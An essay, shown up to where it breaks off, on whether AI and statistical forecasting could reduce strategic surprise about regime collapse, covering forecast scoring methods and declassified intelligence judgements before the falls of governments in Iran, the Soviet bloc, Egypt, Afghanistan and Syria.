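# Can AI forecasting reduce strategic surprise about political upheaval?

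## What is strategic surprise, and what does it mean to forecast an upheaval?

On 16 January 1979 the Shah of Iran flew out of Tehran after a year of strikes and demonstrations, and his government fell within four weeks. *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* recounts how the United States had relied on him to hold back Soviet influence in the Persian Gulf. The United States was not ready for an Iran without him.

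Governments keep intelligence agencies partly to avoid being surprised by political upheaval, and the agencies have often failed at this, from Iran in 1979 to Syria in 2024. Political scientists have tried for decades to do better with statistics, and AI systems can now assign a probability to almost any event. Judging whether any of these efforts helps requires defining "surprise", "warning" and "forecast", because people use the words loosely and the same agency can seem to have done very well or very badly depending on the definition.

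### Surprise and upheaval

Strategic surprise is an important event for which a government was unprepared because it had judged the event unlikely or had not considered it. Older definitions assume an enemy. Richard Betts, who wrote a standard study of surprise attack, described a victim who "does not appreciate whether, when, where, or how the adversary will strike". That description fits Pearl Harbor, but it fits revolutions poorly because a crowd in a foreign capital is usually acting against its own ruler rather than the government that is surprised. Newer definitions are broader. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) counts any significant, unforeseen event that disrupts the status quo, and *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) says only that an adversary is "often" behind the surprise.

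An event may surprise only some governments. Ikani lists Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a strategic surprise for some, though others had seen it coming. A surprise can also be welcome. The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a training aid for analysts, includes the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe as an example. The collapse suited Washington very well, but American officials were less able to take advantage of it than they would have been with warning.

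Political upheaval is the fall or forced replacement of a regime by revolution, mass protest, coup, rebellion or state collapse. An ordinary election defeat does not count, however unexpected. The kinds of upheaval pose different problems for a forecaster. The CIA training aid, which draws on more than two dozen surprises between 1939 and 2010, groups coups with surprise attacks as "sudden hostile action", in which a few people make a plan and hide it. It classes popular overthrows, revolutions and failing states as "system shock", in which a great many people act and nobody controls the result. A spy could in principle steal the plan for a coup, but a revolution has no such plan and is hard to foresee mostly because it is so complex.

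The CIA lists five conditions that tend to accompany coups: an officer corps from a privileged class, a tradition of the army as guardian of the state, a security crisis, conflict between soldiers and civilian leaders, and ambitious officers. It suggests that these may help analysts judge the risk of a coup, if not its timing. Actual cases also don't always fit a single category of upheaval. In Egypt in 2011, crowds filled the squares, but the army took over from Hosni Mubarak.

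The definition of upheaval excludes the removal of a regime by foreign troops, because forecasting that means forecasting a war. When the United States overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003, nobody in Washington needed a forecast of his fall; the open question was what Washington itself would decide. Cases are harder to classify when outsiders use force and expect the regime to collapse from within. *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026), by Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, describes President Trump's certainty that Iran's government would collapse before it could close the Strait of Hormuz. Brenner treats this as a case of a closed mind, alongside Israel's confidence in 1973 that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal. Trump's forecast was one of domestic collapse, even though the pressure came from abroad. A workable rule is to count a regime's fall as an upheaval if rebels,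 crowds or officers brought it down, even where foreigners helped, as NATO's aircraft did in Libya in 2011.

### Strategic and tactical warning

A warning is a judgement that a harmful event has become more likely, passed to decision-makers in time for them to act. A correct estimate that never reaches them is a forecast but not a warning. Many writers on the subject also require that a warning persuade. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024), a study of how American intelligence officers understand their task, repeats a retort attributed to Henry Kissinger: "You warned me, but you didn't convince me."

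Much of the argument about whether anyone can foresee upheaval is about which of two kinds of warning is meant. Strategic warning is notice to a government that conditions have become dangerous, while tactical warning is notice that a specific event is imminent. The distinction owes a good deal to Jack Davis, who worked for the CIA from 1956 and wrote on analytic method. Davis (2003) describes tactical warning as a search for specifics, namely the incident, perpetrator, target and timing. Strategic warning relies mostly on inference, well before such specifics exist, and helps officials choose which of many plausible dangers to prepare for.

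Davis compares the problem to that of a homeowner who cannot know which night a burglar will come but can fit good locks, lights and an alarm. The homeowner pays for these without ever being sure of an attack, and may face some ridicule from the family. Davis concluded that warning should aim to limit damage, and that avoiding surprise altogether was an unrealistic standard. He was also doubtful about tactical warning of internal strife abroad, because relations among foreign groups and leaders are complicated and keep shifting. The homeowner comparison applies fairly well to upheaval. A government that knows a friendly regime may well fall within a year or two can get to know the opposition and update its evacuation plans without knowing the exact day.

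Others use these terms differently. Cynthia Grabo, a leading American warning analyst of the Cold War, reserved strategic warning for the judgement that an enemy had probably decided to use force. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes a military usage in which tactical warning means warning in the final days before a war. Proctor found the usage so contradictory that he wants to drop both terms and classify warning by function, from scanning for new threats to guiding forces during a crisis. His complaint is fair, but Davis's split is useful for upheaval because it corresponds to two forecasting problems of very different difficulty. Proctor cites two historians of warning, John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, who put the horizon of strategic warning at between six months and two years.

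### Why "unstable" cannot be scored

An analyst who writes that a regime is unstable can claim to be right whether the regime falls or is still there five years later, since unstable regimes can last a long time. The statement therefore can't show whether the analyst is any good at forecasting.

Adding a word such as "likely" to a forecast helps less than one might hope, because even official scales define it differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares several of these scales, on which "likely" means 60–90% at NATO, 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority and 66–100% at the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. Readers without a scale in front of them vary more in how they interpret the word. Many organisations, including intelligence agencies, still prefer words to numbers, and one of their reasons, according to *Verbal probabilities*, is that numbers can create an illusion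 of rigour. That worry is reasonable, but readers can misunderstand words given without numbers. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* reports an experiment in which 1,202 people recruited online read a made-up intelligence assessment. Their understanding came closer to NATO's standard when the text gave numerical ranges, with or without the words, than when it gave the words alone.

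A probability forecast gives the percentage chance that a well-defined event will happen by a stated date, such as "there is a 20% chance that the government falls by 31 December". On 1 January, anyone can check whether the government fell, but someone must define "falls" beforehand. The definition must settle, for example, whether a government has fallen if its president resigns under pressure and hands over to a deputy.

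One such forecast proves very little. If the government falls, the analyst who said 20% was not wrong, since things with a 20% chance do happen. Judging accuracy takes many forecasts, which is why IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, paid five university groups between 2011 and 2015 to compete to give the most accurate probabilities for hundreds of political and economic events, as *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes.

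### How to mark a forecaster

Any forecast starts from the base rate, which is how often a kind of event happens across comparable countries and periods. If one in ten comparable countries has an upheaval in a given year, 10% is the sensible forecast for a country when nothing else is known about it. The difficulty is deciding which countries are comparable. Egypt in 2010 could be grouped with all states, with autocracies, or with autocracies that had an ageing ruler and no settled successor, and each group would have given a different base rate.

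IARPA's contest used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25. (Some tournaments add up the gaps for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every figure, so scores from different studies may not be comparable.)

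Two imaginary forecasters, Ana and Ben, estimate the chance of an upheaval in each of ten countries over the coming year. One of the ten will have an upheaval. Ana gives every country 0%. Ben gives 30% to three countries, including the right one, and 2% to the other seven.

| Country | Outcome | Ana's forecast | Ana's squared gap | Ben's forecast | Ben's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one with the upheaval | 1 | 0% | 1.00 | 30% | 0.49 |
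| Each of the two Ben wrongly suspected | 0 | 0% | 0 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Each of the other seven | 0 | 0% | 0 | 2% | 0.0004 |
| Average over all ten | | | 0.100 | | 0.067 |

Ben beats Ana by just 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though only his forecast was useful. He gave his government a list of three countries to prepare for, including the right one, while Ana told hers that nothing would happen anywhere. A third forecaster who knew only the base rate and gave each of the ten countries a 10% chance would score 0.090, beating Ana without singling out any country.

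The reason is that most of the score has nothing to do with skill. As *How to measure metacognition* explains, the Brier score equals the variance of the outcomes, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for resolution, which is roughly how well the forecasts separate risky cases from safe ones. With one upheaval in ten, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for every forecaster. Ana has a calibration penalty of 0.01 and no credit. Ben has a penalty of under 0.001 and a credit of about 0.023. All these numbers shrink as the event gets rarer. With one upheaval among a hundred countries, and Ben still giving 30% to three of them and 2% to the rest, Ana would score 0.010 and Ben 0.007.

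A low Brier score on upheavals is therefore weak evidence of skill unless it beats the score of a base-rate forecast on the same questions. Other scoring rules penalize Ana more heavily, such as the logarithmic score, which gives an unlimited penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens.

Calibration, one of the two skills, is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given 20% happen about 20% of the time. One of Ben's three 30% forecasts came true, which is as close to 30% as three forecasts can get, though ten countries are far too few to establish anyone's calibration. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. The forecaster who gave all ten countries 10% matched the observed frequency perfectly, but those forecasts can't help a minister decide which countries to watch.

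Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. A common measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. If the country that had the upheaval is paired with each country that did not, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the forecaster gave the first country the higher probability, with ties counted as half. Ben ranks the country that had the upheaval above seven of the nine others and ties it with two, so his AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Ana gives all ten countries the same probability, so hers is 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

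But officials usually act on alarms rather than rankings, and an alarm needs a cut-off. With a cut-off of 30%, Ben's government gets three alarms, one of which is followed by an upheaval. The share of alarms followed by the event is called precision. Here it is one third, and it tends to fall as events get rarer. Statistics can't settle whether one in three is good enough, because that depends on the consequences of raising an alarm and of missing an upheaval.

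How much a good score means also depends on lead time and onset. Lead time is the interval between a forecast and the event. A forecaster who waits until tanks are in the street will score very well on every measure above. Onset is the start of upheaval or conflict in a country that was stable before. Anyone can score fairly well by naming countries already in turmoil, but governments usually know about those.

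### Three explanations and three kinds of system

There are three possible explanations for why agencies miss the fall of governments. They may have lacked the information that would have shown the danger. They may have had the information but misread it, usually because it clashed with what they already believed. Or nobody could have predicted the event, however well informed and open-minded, because it depended on chance and on choices that people had not yet made.

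The CIA names all three among the barriers to foresight, and they can occur together in a single case. The distinction matters for AI because each would need a different remedy, and the third might not have one. Brenner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting but not to eliminate strategic surprise, partly because the data are often missing and partly because people will continue to misunderstand the data they have.

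Forecasting systems also fall into three groups. Country-level statistical models use slow-moving facts about each country, such as its regime type and income, to estimate the chance of upheaval over the coming months or years. Event-data models use machine-readable records of who did what to whom, where and when, coded from news and other reports, to look for changes in the pattern of protests, arrests and clashes. Language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, can read the reports directly, reason about them in words and give a probability for a question that nobody has asked before.

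## What did intelligence agencies say before regimes fell?

Each of these explanations has to fit what the agencies wrote and when. The US government has declassified a large part of that record for Iran and the Soviet bloc. For the later cases, most of the evidence comes from leaks, testimony and remarks to reporters, often by people with reputations to protect.

### Iran, 1978–79

Early in 1977, two years before the Shah left, analysts at the State Department's intelligence bureau expected Iran to have "relatively clear sailing until at least the mid-1980s". Byrne (2019), in *Intelligence Reporting on the Iranian Revolution*, notes that they also thought the Shah was in fine health, but he had lymphatic cancer and died of it in July 1980. In the CIA's weekly summary for 18 November 1977, analysts saw no serious domestic threat to the Shah and gave him "an excellent chance to rule into the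 next decade", as quoted in the agency's own post-mortem, *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis* (Devlin and Jervis, 1979).

The unrest began in January 1978, when students in Qom rioted over a newspaper article that called Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, an exiled cleric, a British agent. Within three weeks, State Department analysts reported that the Shah's religious opponents might be in their strongest position since 1963, though they posed no immediate threat to his regime. By 11 May, the CIA was warning in its daily publication that the two sides had little room for compromise, according to notes in the House Intelligence Committee's *U.S. House Report on Iran Intelligence*. Balzer (2019), who blames American policy more than intelligence, finds in *Policy, Perception, and Misperception* that analysts described events fairly well that spring but rarely wrote about where they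 might lead.

In August the CIA concluded in a study titled "Iran after the Shah" that Iran was "not in a revolutionary or even a 'prerevolutionary' situation". According to press reports quoted by Mansur, a draft national estimate used nearly the same words and added that the Shah's opponents lacked "the capacity to be more than troublesome". On 16 August Major Don Adamick of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, predicted more demonstrations but thought the government could probably handle them. In September, about four months before the Shah left the country, the DIA still thought him likely "to remain actively in power over the next ten years", although he had by then imposed martial law, according to Lim in *Why The United States Was Caught Off Guard On Iran*.

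Some officials were gloomier. State Department officials who drafted a paper in late September saw no immediate danger to the Shah but "considerable question" about whether he could survive the next 18 to 24 months. That came close to a usable strategic warning. Officials then dropped the paper for a shorter estimate, which was already out of date when a draft was ready at the end of October. Henry Precht, the department's Iran specialist, gave British diplomats a bleak forecast in October, but Byrne writes that they and his own superiors thought he was well off target.

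Official opinion changed only in early November 1978, after oilfield strikes and major rioting led the Shah to appoint a military government. On 9 November the CIA wrote that he had "reduced substantially his earlier good chance" of preserving the dynasty with its old powers. The monarchy fell 94 days later, on 11 February 1979.

### Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, 1989–91

The American record on the Soviet bloc is better than the one on Iran, but more disputed. Much of it consists of National Intelligence Estimates, joint judgements by all the American agencies. Berkowitz (2008), in *U.S. Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Collapse*, quotes the one from 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev had just taken power. The agencies described a slowing economy and many social problems, but expected none of this to threaten Kremlin rule "over the next five years, and for the foreseeable future".

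In another estimate, from May 1988, analysts described three extreme possibilities for Eastern Europe: popular upheaval, sweeping reform and a conservative backlash. Fischer (1999) observes in *At Cold War's End*, a CIA history, that all three came about. But the analysts also expected Gorbachev to intervene as a last resort to preserve communist rule, and he never did. Communist governments collapsed across the region between August and December 1989.

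By late 1988 the CIA had given little thought to political collapse in the Soviet Union. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the agency's Office of Soviet Analysis, told Congress at the time that it had "never really looked at the Soviet Union as a political entity" in which pressure for transformation was building. He added that if anyone inside the government had written such a study, people would have been "calling for my head".

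Within a year his old office was much blunter. In September 1989 its analysts predicted continuing crises and larger-scale instability, with the gravest threat coming from ethnic violence and secession. But in a November 1989 estimate covering the next two years, the majority of the intelligence community thought the turmoil would be manageable without repression severe enough to derail reform. The CIA dissented, and John Helgerson, its head of analysis, wrote of "a significant chance" that Gorbachev would progressively lose control of events. Hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev 21 months after the estimate, and the Soviet Union ceased to exist four months after that.

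The warnings became more specific as the crisis deepened. On 25 April 1991 the Office of Soviet Analysis completed a memo for the White House, "The Soviet Cauldron", which raised the possibility of a hardline coup and predicted that such a coup would probably fail. On 17 August President George H. W. Bush read in his daily CIA briefing that the hardliners might feel compelled to act before 20 August, when Gorbachev was due to sign a treaty giving power to the Soviet republics. The hardliners began their coup the next day, and it failed.

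Robert Gates, Bush's deputy national security adviser, later described that briefing as a warning, but Bush recalled that they had "no specific information on what might happen or when". Berkowitz points out that they agreed on the facts but disagreed about what counts as a warning.

The agencies were usually weakest on timing. In July 1991 they thought a revolution would probably remove the Soviet Communist Party from power within five years, and the party fell in less than six months. In September they declared the Soviet Union dead but did not foresee that 15 independent countries would replace it by the end of the year. In February 1990 an inter-agency team had assessed Germany's future without considering unification, which happened that October.

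### Did the CIA miss the Soviet collapse?

Stansfield Turner, who directed the CIA from 1977 to 1981, wrote in a 1991 article of "the enormity of this failure" and said that the agencies' corporate view had "missed by a mile". Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan became the most prominent critic, and newspapers repeated for years that the CIA had mistaken a ruined economy for a powerful one.

The agency's defenders cite papers from the mid-1970s onwards, collected in MacEachin's *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union*, that describe a deteriorating economy. The collection includes Turner's own testimony to Congress between 1977 and 1980, in which he called the Soviet economy bleak and its further decline inevitable. That testimony is hard to reconcile with his later complaint that he never heard the agencies suggest that many Soviets recognised a growing, systemic economic problem. Outside economists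 who reviewed the CIA's work for the House intelligence committee in 1991 found flaws in its methods but could not see how anyone had read its public reports as describing a boom.

Berkowitz calls the overall performance "generally good and sometimes outstanding". He excuses the 1985 estimate because it looked five years ahead and the collapse came just after that. This is too generous, since the estimate's forecast also covered "the foreseeable future". Berkowitz, MacEachin and Fischer have all worked for the CIA, though the papers they cite are now public.

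The agencies' critics and defenders are largely answering different questions. The agencies saw early that the Soviet economy was failing, but they did not foresee that the state would break up. MacEachin concedes that the CIA never forecast the breakup as the inevitable event its critics now describe. The CIA did warn of the threat to Gorbachev's hold on power nearly two years ahead, which is strategic warning by any ordinary standard, although it had to do so as a dissent. Gates credits the pessimistic assessments with prompting the White House to set up a secret group under Condoleezza Rice to plan for a Soviet collapse. The record on Eastern Europe is weaker, because the agencies misjudged the most important fact, Moscow's willingness to use force.

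### Tunisia and Egypt, 2011

The Arab uprisings of 2011 caught many agencies off guard, as Lim notes in Open Briefing's *Why the United States was caught off-guard on Iran*. The uprisings moved much faster than Iran's revolution had. In July 2009 the American ambassador in Tunis, Robert Godec, cabled that the risks to the regime's long-term stability were increasing, but he gave no date or probability. A street vendor set himself on fire on 17 December 2010, and President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali fled Tunisia four weeks later, on 14 January.

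On 25 January, the first day of mass protests in Cairo, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton told reporters that the US considered the Egyptian government stable. The same day, Aviv Kochavi, the head of Israeli military intelligence, told a parliamentary committee that he saw no present danger to the government. Israel had strong reasons to watch Egypt closely, since the two countries share a border and a peace treaty. Mubarak resigned 17 days later.

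Stephanie O'Sullivan, a senior CIA official, told the Senate on 3 February that the agencies had warned President Obama about instability in Egypt late in 2010, without knowing what would set it off. She may well be right, but without the text of the warnings, outsiders can't tell whether the analysts gave any odds or simply called Egypt unstable.

### Kabul, 2021

US intelligence agencies expected the Afghan government to fall, or at least come close, and were wrong mainly about how soon. In their annual threat assessment of April 2021, they wrote that the government would "struggle to hold the Taliban at bay" without foreign support, according to DW's *German spies saw Kabul fall as 'rather unlikely'*. President Biden announced the withdrawal of American troops on 14 April.

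On 17 May 2021 the CIA issued a report entitled "Government at Risk of Collapse Following U.S. Withdrawal", which estimated that the Afghan government would fall by the end of the year. This account, based on summaries of the classified papers, appears in AllSides' *Four US intelligence agencies produced extensive reports* (2021). The government fell 90 days after the report, as forecast. But within a few weeks of issuing it, CIA analysts had lengthened their estimate to a fall within two years, according to the security news site OODA Loop. The DIA suggested in June that the Taliban would need 12 months to take over rural areas, and in July that the government would hold Kabul.

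Other analysts were more worried. In July the CIA also reported that the Afghan government had lost control of the roads into the capital and that its survival was at serious risk (Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Reports warned of Afghan defeat*). On 11 August a US defence official, citing a new intelligence assessment, told Reuters that the Taliban could isolate Kabul in 30 days and might take it in 90 (Daily Sabah, *Taliban may close circle on Kabul in 30 days, capture in 90*). President Ashraf Ghani fled four days later, while American troops were still in the country.

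A congressional official told CBS News that this timeline had always been within the range of possibilities, "albeit at the far end of that range". That may be true, but it is a weak defence unless the agencies had put a probability on that end of the range. Timothy Bergreen, a former staff director of the House intelligence committee, argued that predicting the exact date, 15 August, is not the job of intelligence. He is right, but the withdrawal plan depended on the government lasting for some time, so the difference between three months and two years mattered a great deal. The official American inquiry, the Afghanistan War Commission (2026), was still reviewing newly released documents in August 2026.

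### Damascus, 2024

Syria has the thinnest public record, because governments have released little of what their agencies told them before Bashar al-Assad fell. Rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham began an offensive near Aleppo on 27 November 2024, and Assad fled to Moscow 11 days later, on 8 December. Governments' conduct before the offensive suggests that many expected him to last. The Arab League had readmitted Syria in May 2023 after more than a decade, and Italy named an ambassador to Damascus in July 2024. By 7 December, the day before the regime fell, American officials were telling reporters that it could fall within days.

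| Regime | Judgement | Outcome | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | CIA, August 1978: not even "prerevolutionary" | Monarchy fell, 11 February 1979 | About 6 months |
| Iran | DIA, September 1978: Shah likely to stay in power for ten years | Same | About 5 months |
| Eastern Europe | US estimate, May 1988: upheaval possible; Moscow would intervene as a last resort | Communist governments fell, August–December 1989; Moscow did not intervene | 15–19 months |
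| Soviet Union | US estimate, November 1989: turmoil manageable; CIA dissented | State dissolved, December 1991 | 25 months |
| Soviet Union | CIA, April 1991: coup possible, would probably fail | Coup failed, August 1991 | About 4 months |
| Tunisia | US ambassador, July 2009: risks to long-term stability increasing | Ben Ali fled, 14 January 2011 | 18 months |
| Egypt | Israeli military intelligence chief, 25 January 2011: no present danger | Mubarak resigned, 11 February 2011 | 17 days |
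| Afghanistan | CIA, 17 May 2021: government would fall by year's end | Ghani fled, 15 August 2021 | 90 days |
| Afghanistan | US assessment reported 11 August 2021: Kabul might fall in 90 days | Same | 4 days |
| Syria | US officials, 7 December 2024: could fall within days | Assad fled, 8 December 2024 | 1 day |

### Collapses that did not come

The table includes only regimes that fell or faced a coup, so it can't show how often agencies raise false alarms. Devlin and Jervis made this point in 1979, arguing that agencies usually hold post-mortems only after failing to foresee trouble, which makes complacency look like the typical mistake. Devlin and Jervis also suspected that many of the people who were right about the Shah in 1978 had wrongly expected his fall before.

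False alarms are also easy to find, some of them in the same countries. In March 1988 the American agencies judged that Najibullah, the communist ruler of Afghanistan, would not long survive the withdrawal of Soviet troops. The last troops left in February 1989, but he stayed in power until April 1992. The agencies made the opposite error in 2021, when they overestimated how long the Afghan government would last.

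In January 2012 Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, told a parliamentary committee that the Assad family would lose power within a few weeks, but it ruled for almost 13 more years. American agencies were also too pessimistic about what would follow the Soviet collapse. In November 1991 they predicted the worst civil disorder there since the Bolsheviks consolidated power, but that did not happen that winter. President Trump also wrongly forecast a collapse in Iran in 2026.

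### How accurate are intelligence forecasts in general?

A fair test would score all of an agency's forecasts rather than the memorable ones. Mandel and Barnes (2014) did this in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* for the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes for senior officials in Ottawa. Between March 2005 and December 2011, the division's 15 analysts attached numerical probabilities to most of their forecasts in internal drafts but left the numbers out of the finished reports. Two experts from outside the division checked whether the forecasts came true. After excluding forecasts that were too vague to score, and a few others, Mandel and Barnes had 1,514 left.

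The analysts' forecasts were very accurate. In 94% of cases, they put the probability above 50% for events that happened and below 50% for those that didn't. Their AUC was 0.94, and their average Brier score was 0.074, compared with the 0.240 that a forecaster who knew only the base rate would have scored on the same questions. Treating the forecasts without numbers as 50% guesses raised the Brier score only to 0.097. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't, with an AUC of 0.95 against 0.91.

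The analysts' forecasts were also well calibrated. The typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency was about 13 percentage points, mostly because the analysts were too cautious. Mandel and Barnes shrank the gap to under 5 points by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by reading 75% as 90% and 25% as 10%. The Canadian forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, which is impressive on its own. In an earlier study of political experts by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, even the best forecasters' predictions accounted for only about 20%, though the comparison is rough because the two groups answered different questions.

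A unit with these scores could still have missed every revolution in its region. The base-rate score of 0.240 implies that about 40% or about 60% of the forecast events happened, so rare events made up a small part of the total. The events also included things staying as they were, so if an analyst wrote that a president would not lose power and the president stayed, that counted as an event that occurred.

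Suppose that ten of the 1,514 forecasts concerned governments that later fell, and that the analysts had given each a 10% chance of falling. Each of the ten would have a squared gap of 0.81, which is very poor, but together they would add only about 0.005 to the Brier score, which is averaged over all 1,514 forecasts. The average gives a missed revolution the same weight as a missed cabinet reshuffle, even though the revolution matters more to ministers. The ten misses might not harm calibration at all. A service that gives a 10% chance to each of 200 events is perfectly calibrated if 20 of them happen, even if those 20 include every revolution of the decade.

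The Canadian data run to the end of 2011, and the division's region included Tunisia, Egypt and Libya. Mandel and Barnes do not score the forecasts for those countries separately, so their paper doesn't show how well the analysts did on the Arab Spring.

In a larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes used 3,622 forecasts to test whether the analysts had done well because most of the questions were easy. They found no support for this explanation. Key judgements, the forecasts that analysts put forward as most important, were as accurate as the rest. This is a good reason to doubt that trivial questions raised the analysts' score, but it doesn't show that the analysts could foresee upheaval, because an important question need not be about a rare event.

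A useful record would list every government whose survival an agency had assessed, including those that lasted, and the odds the agency gave each. In 1979, Devlin and Jervis urged the CIA to study its false alarms and successes as well as its failures. In 2014, Mandel and Barnes found that intelligence organisations still seldom tracked the accuracy of their forecasts.

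## Did the agencies lack the information they needed?

On 11 November 1978, as the Shah's government was collapsing, President Carter wrote to his Secretary of State, national security adviser and CIA director to complain about the quality of intelligence. Balzer describes the White House as blaming intelligence rather than policy. The Press, a New Zealand daily, soon offered an explanation, reporting that the Americans had relied on SAVAK, the Shah's secret police. It argued that with better and earlier intelligence, Washington could have encouraged the Shah to form a coalition with moderate opponents while there was still time.

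An agency may lack information because nobody has collected it, even though anyone could find it, or because someone is hiding it. More and better spying could help in those cases. But if the people concerned have not yet decided what to do, spying can't reveal their decision.

### Secrets and mysteries

Joseph Nye, a political scientist who had chaired the council that produces America's National Intelligence Estimates, explained the usual distinction between secrets and mysteries to a government commission in *Testimony of Joseph Nye* (1996). A spy can steal a secret, such as the size of the warhead on a Soviet missile, but not the answer to a mystery, because nobody knows it. Nye's example of a mystery was whether Boris Yeltsin would still be in power in Russia a year later. Yeltsin was, but in January 1996 that depended on an election that Russians had not yet held.

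In Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*, Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the same council, contrasts mysteries with puzzles rather than with secrets. A puzzle has an answer, even if nobody has found it. The answer to a mystery depends on future interactions among many factors, so an analyst can only identify the important ones and judge how they might combine. The term "puzzle" is useful because it also covers facts that aren't secret, such as the size of a crowd in Tehran in 1978, which anyone with a view of the street could have guessed fairly well.

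Nye thought that good analysis of mysteries relies heavily on open sources, and that agencies focused on stealing secrets may neglect those sources. This seems true of revolutions. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis (2010) revisits the post-mortem on Iran he co-wrote for the CIA in 1979 and concludes that "secrets are rarely at the heart of revolutions".

### What was missing in Iran

Jervis rejects the claim that the CIA relied on SAVAK, Iran's secret police, for information about the country's politics. Almost none of the reports he saw on Iranian politics and the opposition came from SAVAK, which collected a great deal about the protests but didn't share it. The CIA's head of analysis believed the agency had relied on SAVAK, so senior officials may have thought their analysts knew much more than they did. The CIA had only two political analysts and two economic analysts for Iran. Its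 officers in the country gave priority to communism, terrorism against Americans and the secret listening posts that monitored Soviet missile tests.

The largest gap was the lack of contact with the religious opposition. The few opponents whom American officials met came mostly from the National Front, a secular, middle-class group that played only a small part in the revolution. No American official interviewed a rank-and-file protester. The embassy did not report how big the demonstrations were, so analysts in Washington could not tell whether 10,000 or 100,000 people were in the streets. Millions of Iranians hated the Shah, but Jervis and his co-author found the word "hate" in official documents only once, in a report that one ayatollah hated another. An AI system reading the same cables would have lacked the same information.

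Better contacts among Iranians would probably have made the forecasts gloomier. American consuls outside Tehran mixed with a wider range of Iranians, and in May 1978 the consul in Shiraz reported that "Anti-Shah sentiment runs deep and broad in Iranian society". But knowing that people disliked the regime was not enough to predict the revolution. Anthony Parsons, the British ambassador, later wrote that his embassy had no illusions about the regime's popularity. It failed to anticipate that groups with separate grievances would combine. Contacts in the secular opposition could even have done harm, since its members understood events no better than the CIA did.

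Almost no Americans in Iran spoke good Persian, which helps explain why they met so few ordinary Iranians. With more Persian speakers, they could have made other contacts, but I doubt fluency alone would have changed the forecast.

The CIA's senior political analyst on Iran knew the language and culture extremely well and had studied the clergy in depth, but he did not see radical Islam emerging as a political force.

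Khomeini's recorded sermons would have been easy to collect. They circulated freely on cassette, and the same analyst told the CIA's Tehran station where in the bazaar to look, but Washington received only one tape. The sermons would have added little about Khomeini's aims, which were public. According to Byrne, a draft intelligence estimate noted that Khomeini had called for years for the Shah's removal and a theocracy. Jervis suggests that the tapes, together with conversations in streets and mosques, might have shown how far Iranian nationalism had turned against the Shah as a supposed American puppet. The tapes' reach was probably more informative than their content, and a rough monthly count of the stalls selling them could have given analysts some measure of the movement's growth.

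The Shah's cancer was a true secret. As far as Jervis can tell, his French doctors did not tell even their own government. The CIA expected the Shah to use massive force if the unrest became dangerous, and Jervis suspects that the cancer was one reason he never did. A crackdown would have made the army more powerful shortly before the Shah's inexperienced son inherited the throne, and the army might then have controlled him. An analyst who knew about the cancer could hardly have given the Shah an excellent chance of ruling into the next decade, so knowing about it would have changed the long-range forecasts more than knowing any other fact. The analyst still could not have been sure what the Shah would do in 1978, since a dying ruler might also use force to secure his dynasty.

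Some of the information the analysts needed did not exist that summer. Protesters could not know how many deaths they would endure before staying home, and Khomeini himself misjudged some of what followed.

Much of the American ignorance also came from officials' earlier judgement that the regime was stable, which led them to give Iran's domestic politics a low priority. Lim notes that arms control, peace between Egypt and Israel, and relations with China came first. Officials knew so little about Iranians outside the elite that they had little reason to change their minds.

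### Soviet economic statistics

The United States made a far greater effort to collect information on the Soviet Union. According to Jervis, only the Soviet Union and, to a lesser extent, China had more than a handful of analysts studying them during the Cold War. By the late 1970s the Americans had tapped undersea cables that carried Soviet naval secrets, and a Polish colonel, Ryszard Kuklinski, was passing them the Warsaw Pact's military plans. Washington used these sources to solve puzzles about weapons and war plans, which were its priority.

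The economy was harder to assess because the Soviet government's own figures were unreliable. In 1987 the economist Grigorii Khanin and the journalist Vasily Selyunin argued in the Moscow journal *Novy Mir* that national income had grown six- or sevenfold since 1928. Official figures showed growth of more than eightyfold. Factory managers had good reason to exaggerate their output, so any figures a spy stole from the government might have contained the same errors.

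Accurate statistics would probably not have changed the forecast much. The CIA was already reporting economic decline. Better figures might have made it look steeper and strengthened the pessimists' case, but analysts cannot tell from a failing economy alone whether or when a state will break up. North Korea's government, for example, survived a famine in the 1990s. The Soviet outcome depended on choices that Gorbachev, the hardliners and the republics had not yet made in 1985, so it was unknown in Moscow as well as in Washington.

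### Asking people who are afraid to answer

Devlin and Jervis concluded that analysts of Iran lacked knowledge of what people across the wider society thought and how strongly they felt. Pollsters can supply some of this knowledge in a democracy, but people in a repressive state may tell pollsters they support the ruler because they fear the consequences of saying otherwise, a form of preference falsification. Others may refuse to take part. In 2024, the Levada Center, a respected Russian pollster, found that 85–87% of Russians said they approved of Vladimir Putin (iStories, 2024), but it was hard to know how many of them meant it.

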